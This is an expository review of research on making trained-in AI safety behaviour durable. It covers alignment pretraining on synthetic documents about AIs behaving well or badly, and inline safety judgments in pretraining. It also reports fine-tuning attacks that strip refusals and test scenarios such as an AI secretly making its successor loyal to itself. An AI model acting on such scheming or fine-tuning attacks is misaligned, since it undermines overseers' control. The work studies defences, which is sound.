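Some research suggests that fine-tuned models tend to slip back toward what they learned in pretraining. If so, a developer could make good behavior more durable by teaching it in pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction, about AI systems that behave well in high-stakes situations. For another, they added documents about AIs behaving badly. The additions made up about 1% of the training tokens.

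The researchers tested the models on scenarios with a good and a bad option, such as whether an AI should secretly make its successor loyal to itself. The ordinary model chose the bad option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the positive documents. The improvement extended to scenarios from textbooks, for which the researchers had written no documents, where the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the training data helped less, reducing the two rates to 31% and 22%.

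The benefit of the positive documents lasted through later training. All the models went through the same fine-tuning on more than 2 million conversations, then training on pairs of better and worse responses. Afterward, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad option 34% of the time, and the model trained on the positive documents chose it 9% of the time. The negative documents raised the rate from 45% to 51% at first, but after the later training, the model trained on them did better than the ordinary one. Whether a tendency lasts evidently depends on more than how early the model learned it.

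Adding positive documents only in the last 1% of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout, even with about a tenth as many documents. The rate after the later training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present throughout. The Hubble experiments also found that models memorized material more strongly when it came late in training, but they didn't test behavior.

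The models trained on positive documents scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on general benchmarks, and the documents did not protect them from emergent misalignment. The tests were simple choices between two options, so they are weak evidence of how a model would act over a long task.

#### Many documents, few repeats

The positive documents were probably not repeated much, if at all. Tice and colleagues generated about 15 million documents of both kinds, totaling 11 billion tokens, and roughly half were positive. The model trained on positive documents throughout pretraining used about 5.5 billion tokens of them, or about one pass through the set.

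There were about 2,800 positive documents for each scenario, so a model that saw each document only once still trained on each scenario thousands of times. Repeating a behavior in varied wording this way produced broad and fairly durable improvement, but that doesn't show that repeating 28 documents 100 times each would do the same.

#### Safety judgments throughout the text

Li and colleagues divided ordinary web text into segments of up to about 100 words. After each one, they inserted a short judgment from a small classifier, stating whether the segment was safe and, if not, what was wrong with it. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this way, then fine-tuned it on conversations with judgments in the same format. When the finished model judges its own text to be unsafe, it stops writing.

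They argue for this method because removing harmful text isn't enough when a model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of drugs and their effects. A model that has learned which drug causes heart failure as a side effect can often answer someone who asks how to cause heart failure, even if no training example went from the effect to the drug. After further fine-tuning on harmless data, a model trained without such examples still answered 43% of the harmful questions, compared with 2% for a model with safety judgments in its training data.

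The best evidence of durability in the web-text models comes from comparing models trained on the judgments in both pretraining and fine-tuning with models trained on them only in fine-tuning. An attacker who fine-tuned the models on harmful examples quickly removed the behavior from the fine-tuning-only models but not from those trained on the judgments in both stages. The model trained on them in both stages also recognized 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the fine-tuning-only model.

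The number of judgments, as well as their timing, could explain that difference. The first kind of model saw a judgment about every 100 words, so it trained on hundreds of millions more of them. The judgments were nearly identical, but the text before them kept changing, so the model couldn't do well by memorizing particular passages. Li and colleagues did not test how several passes over the same text would affect the result.

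#### Repeating old examples during later training

Li and colleagues also supported the defense during the attacks by mixing about 30 examples from the model's original fine-tuning data into the attacker's dataset and changing the prompt format so that every answer began with a safety judgment. A company that runs fine-tuning as a service can do both, but it can't make people do so once they have downloaded the model.

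Without this help, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose from 0% to about 21% after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, and from 7% to about 80% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Early safety training alone was therefore not durable enough.

Reusing those 30 examples is a form of repetition that comes when the behavior is at risk. It may preserve a trained-in behavior better than extra epochs before release, because it directly counteracts the later training. But the researchers removed the examples and the prompt change together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

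### Evidence that isolates repetition

There is little direct evidence on how repetition affects trained-in behavior. None of the experiments above varies how often the safety examples are repeated while keeping the amount of training and the kinds of examples the same.

A few studies from reasoning research are more relevant because they held the number of updates fixed. Prasanna, Tay and Westover found less transfer of an animal preference between models when data was repeated, and Ren and colleagues found a slightly lower truthfulness score. Both results are weak evidence of how repetition would affect refusals.

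A developer could test this at little expense by fine-tuning one copy of a model for 16 epochs on 500 safety examples and another for one epoch on 8,000 examples of the same kinds and lengths. Testing both copies on unfamiliar attacks would measure the breadth of the trained behavior, and retesting them after fine-tuning both on the same harmless data would measure its durability. A third copy, trained for one epoch on the 500 examples, would show how much the repeats had added.

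The table shows what the existing studies varied instead.

| Study | Repetition of examples | Length of training | Amount of unique data | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Not compared | Changed with the amount of data | 3 to 350 million tokens | Test-like dilemmas, advice, documents and stories |
| Cao and colleagues | 2 or 15 epochs | 1,500 to 161,000 examples, counting repeats | 100 to 80,426 examples | Random samples of one mix |
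| Schreiber and Goldstein | None | Up to 43 updates for code | Grew with length | Code or medical advice |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not compared | Compared by training loss | Differed between datasets | Several narrow subjects |
| Rao and colleagues | Third stage reused data from the first | Three stages | Up to 6,000 pairs of answers | Order of safe and risky advice, and answer length |
| Springer and colleagues | Not compared | 4 to 128 billion tokens in small models, up to 3 trillion in larger ones | Grew with length | Same source within each comparison |
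| Tice and colleagues | About one pass over the positive documents | Nearly constant | 0.5 to 5.5 billion tokens of added documents | Good or bad AI behavior, added early or late |
| Li and colleagues | Not compared | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Safety judgments in both stages or only in fine-tuning |
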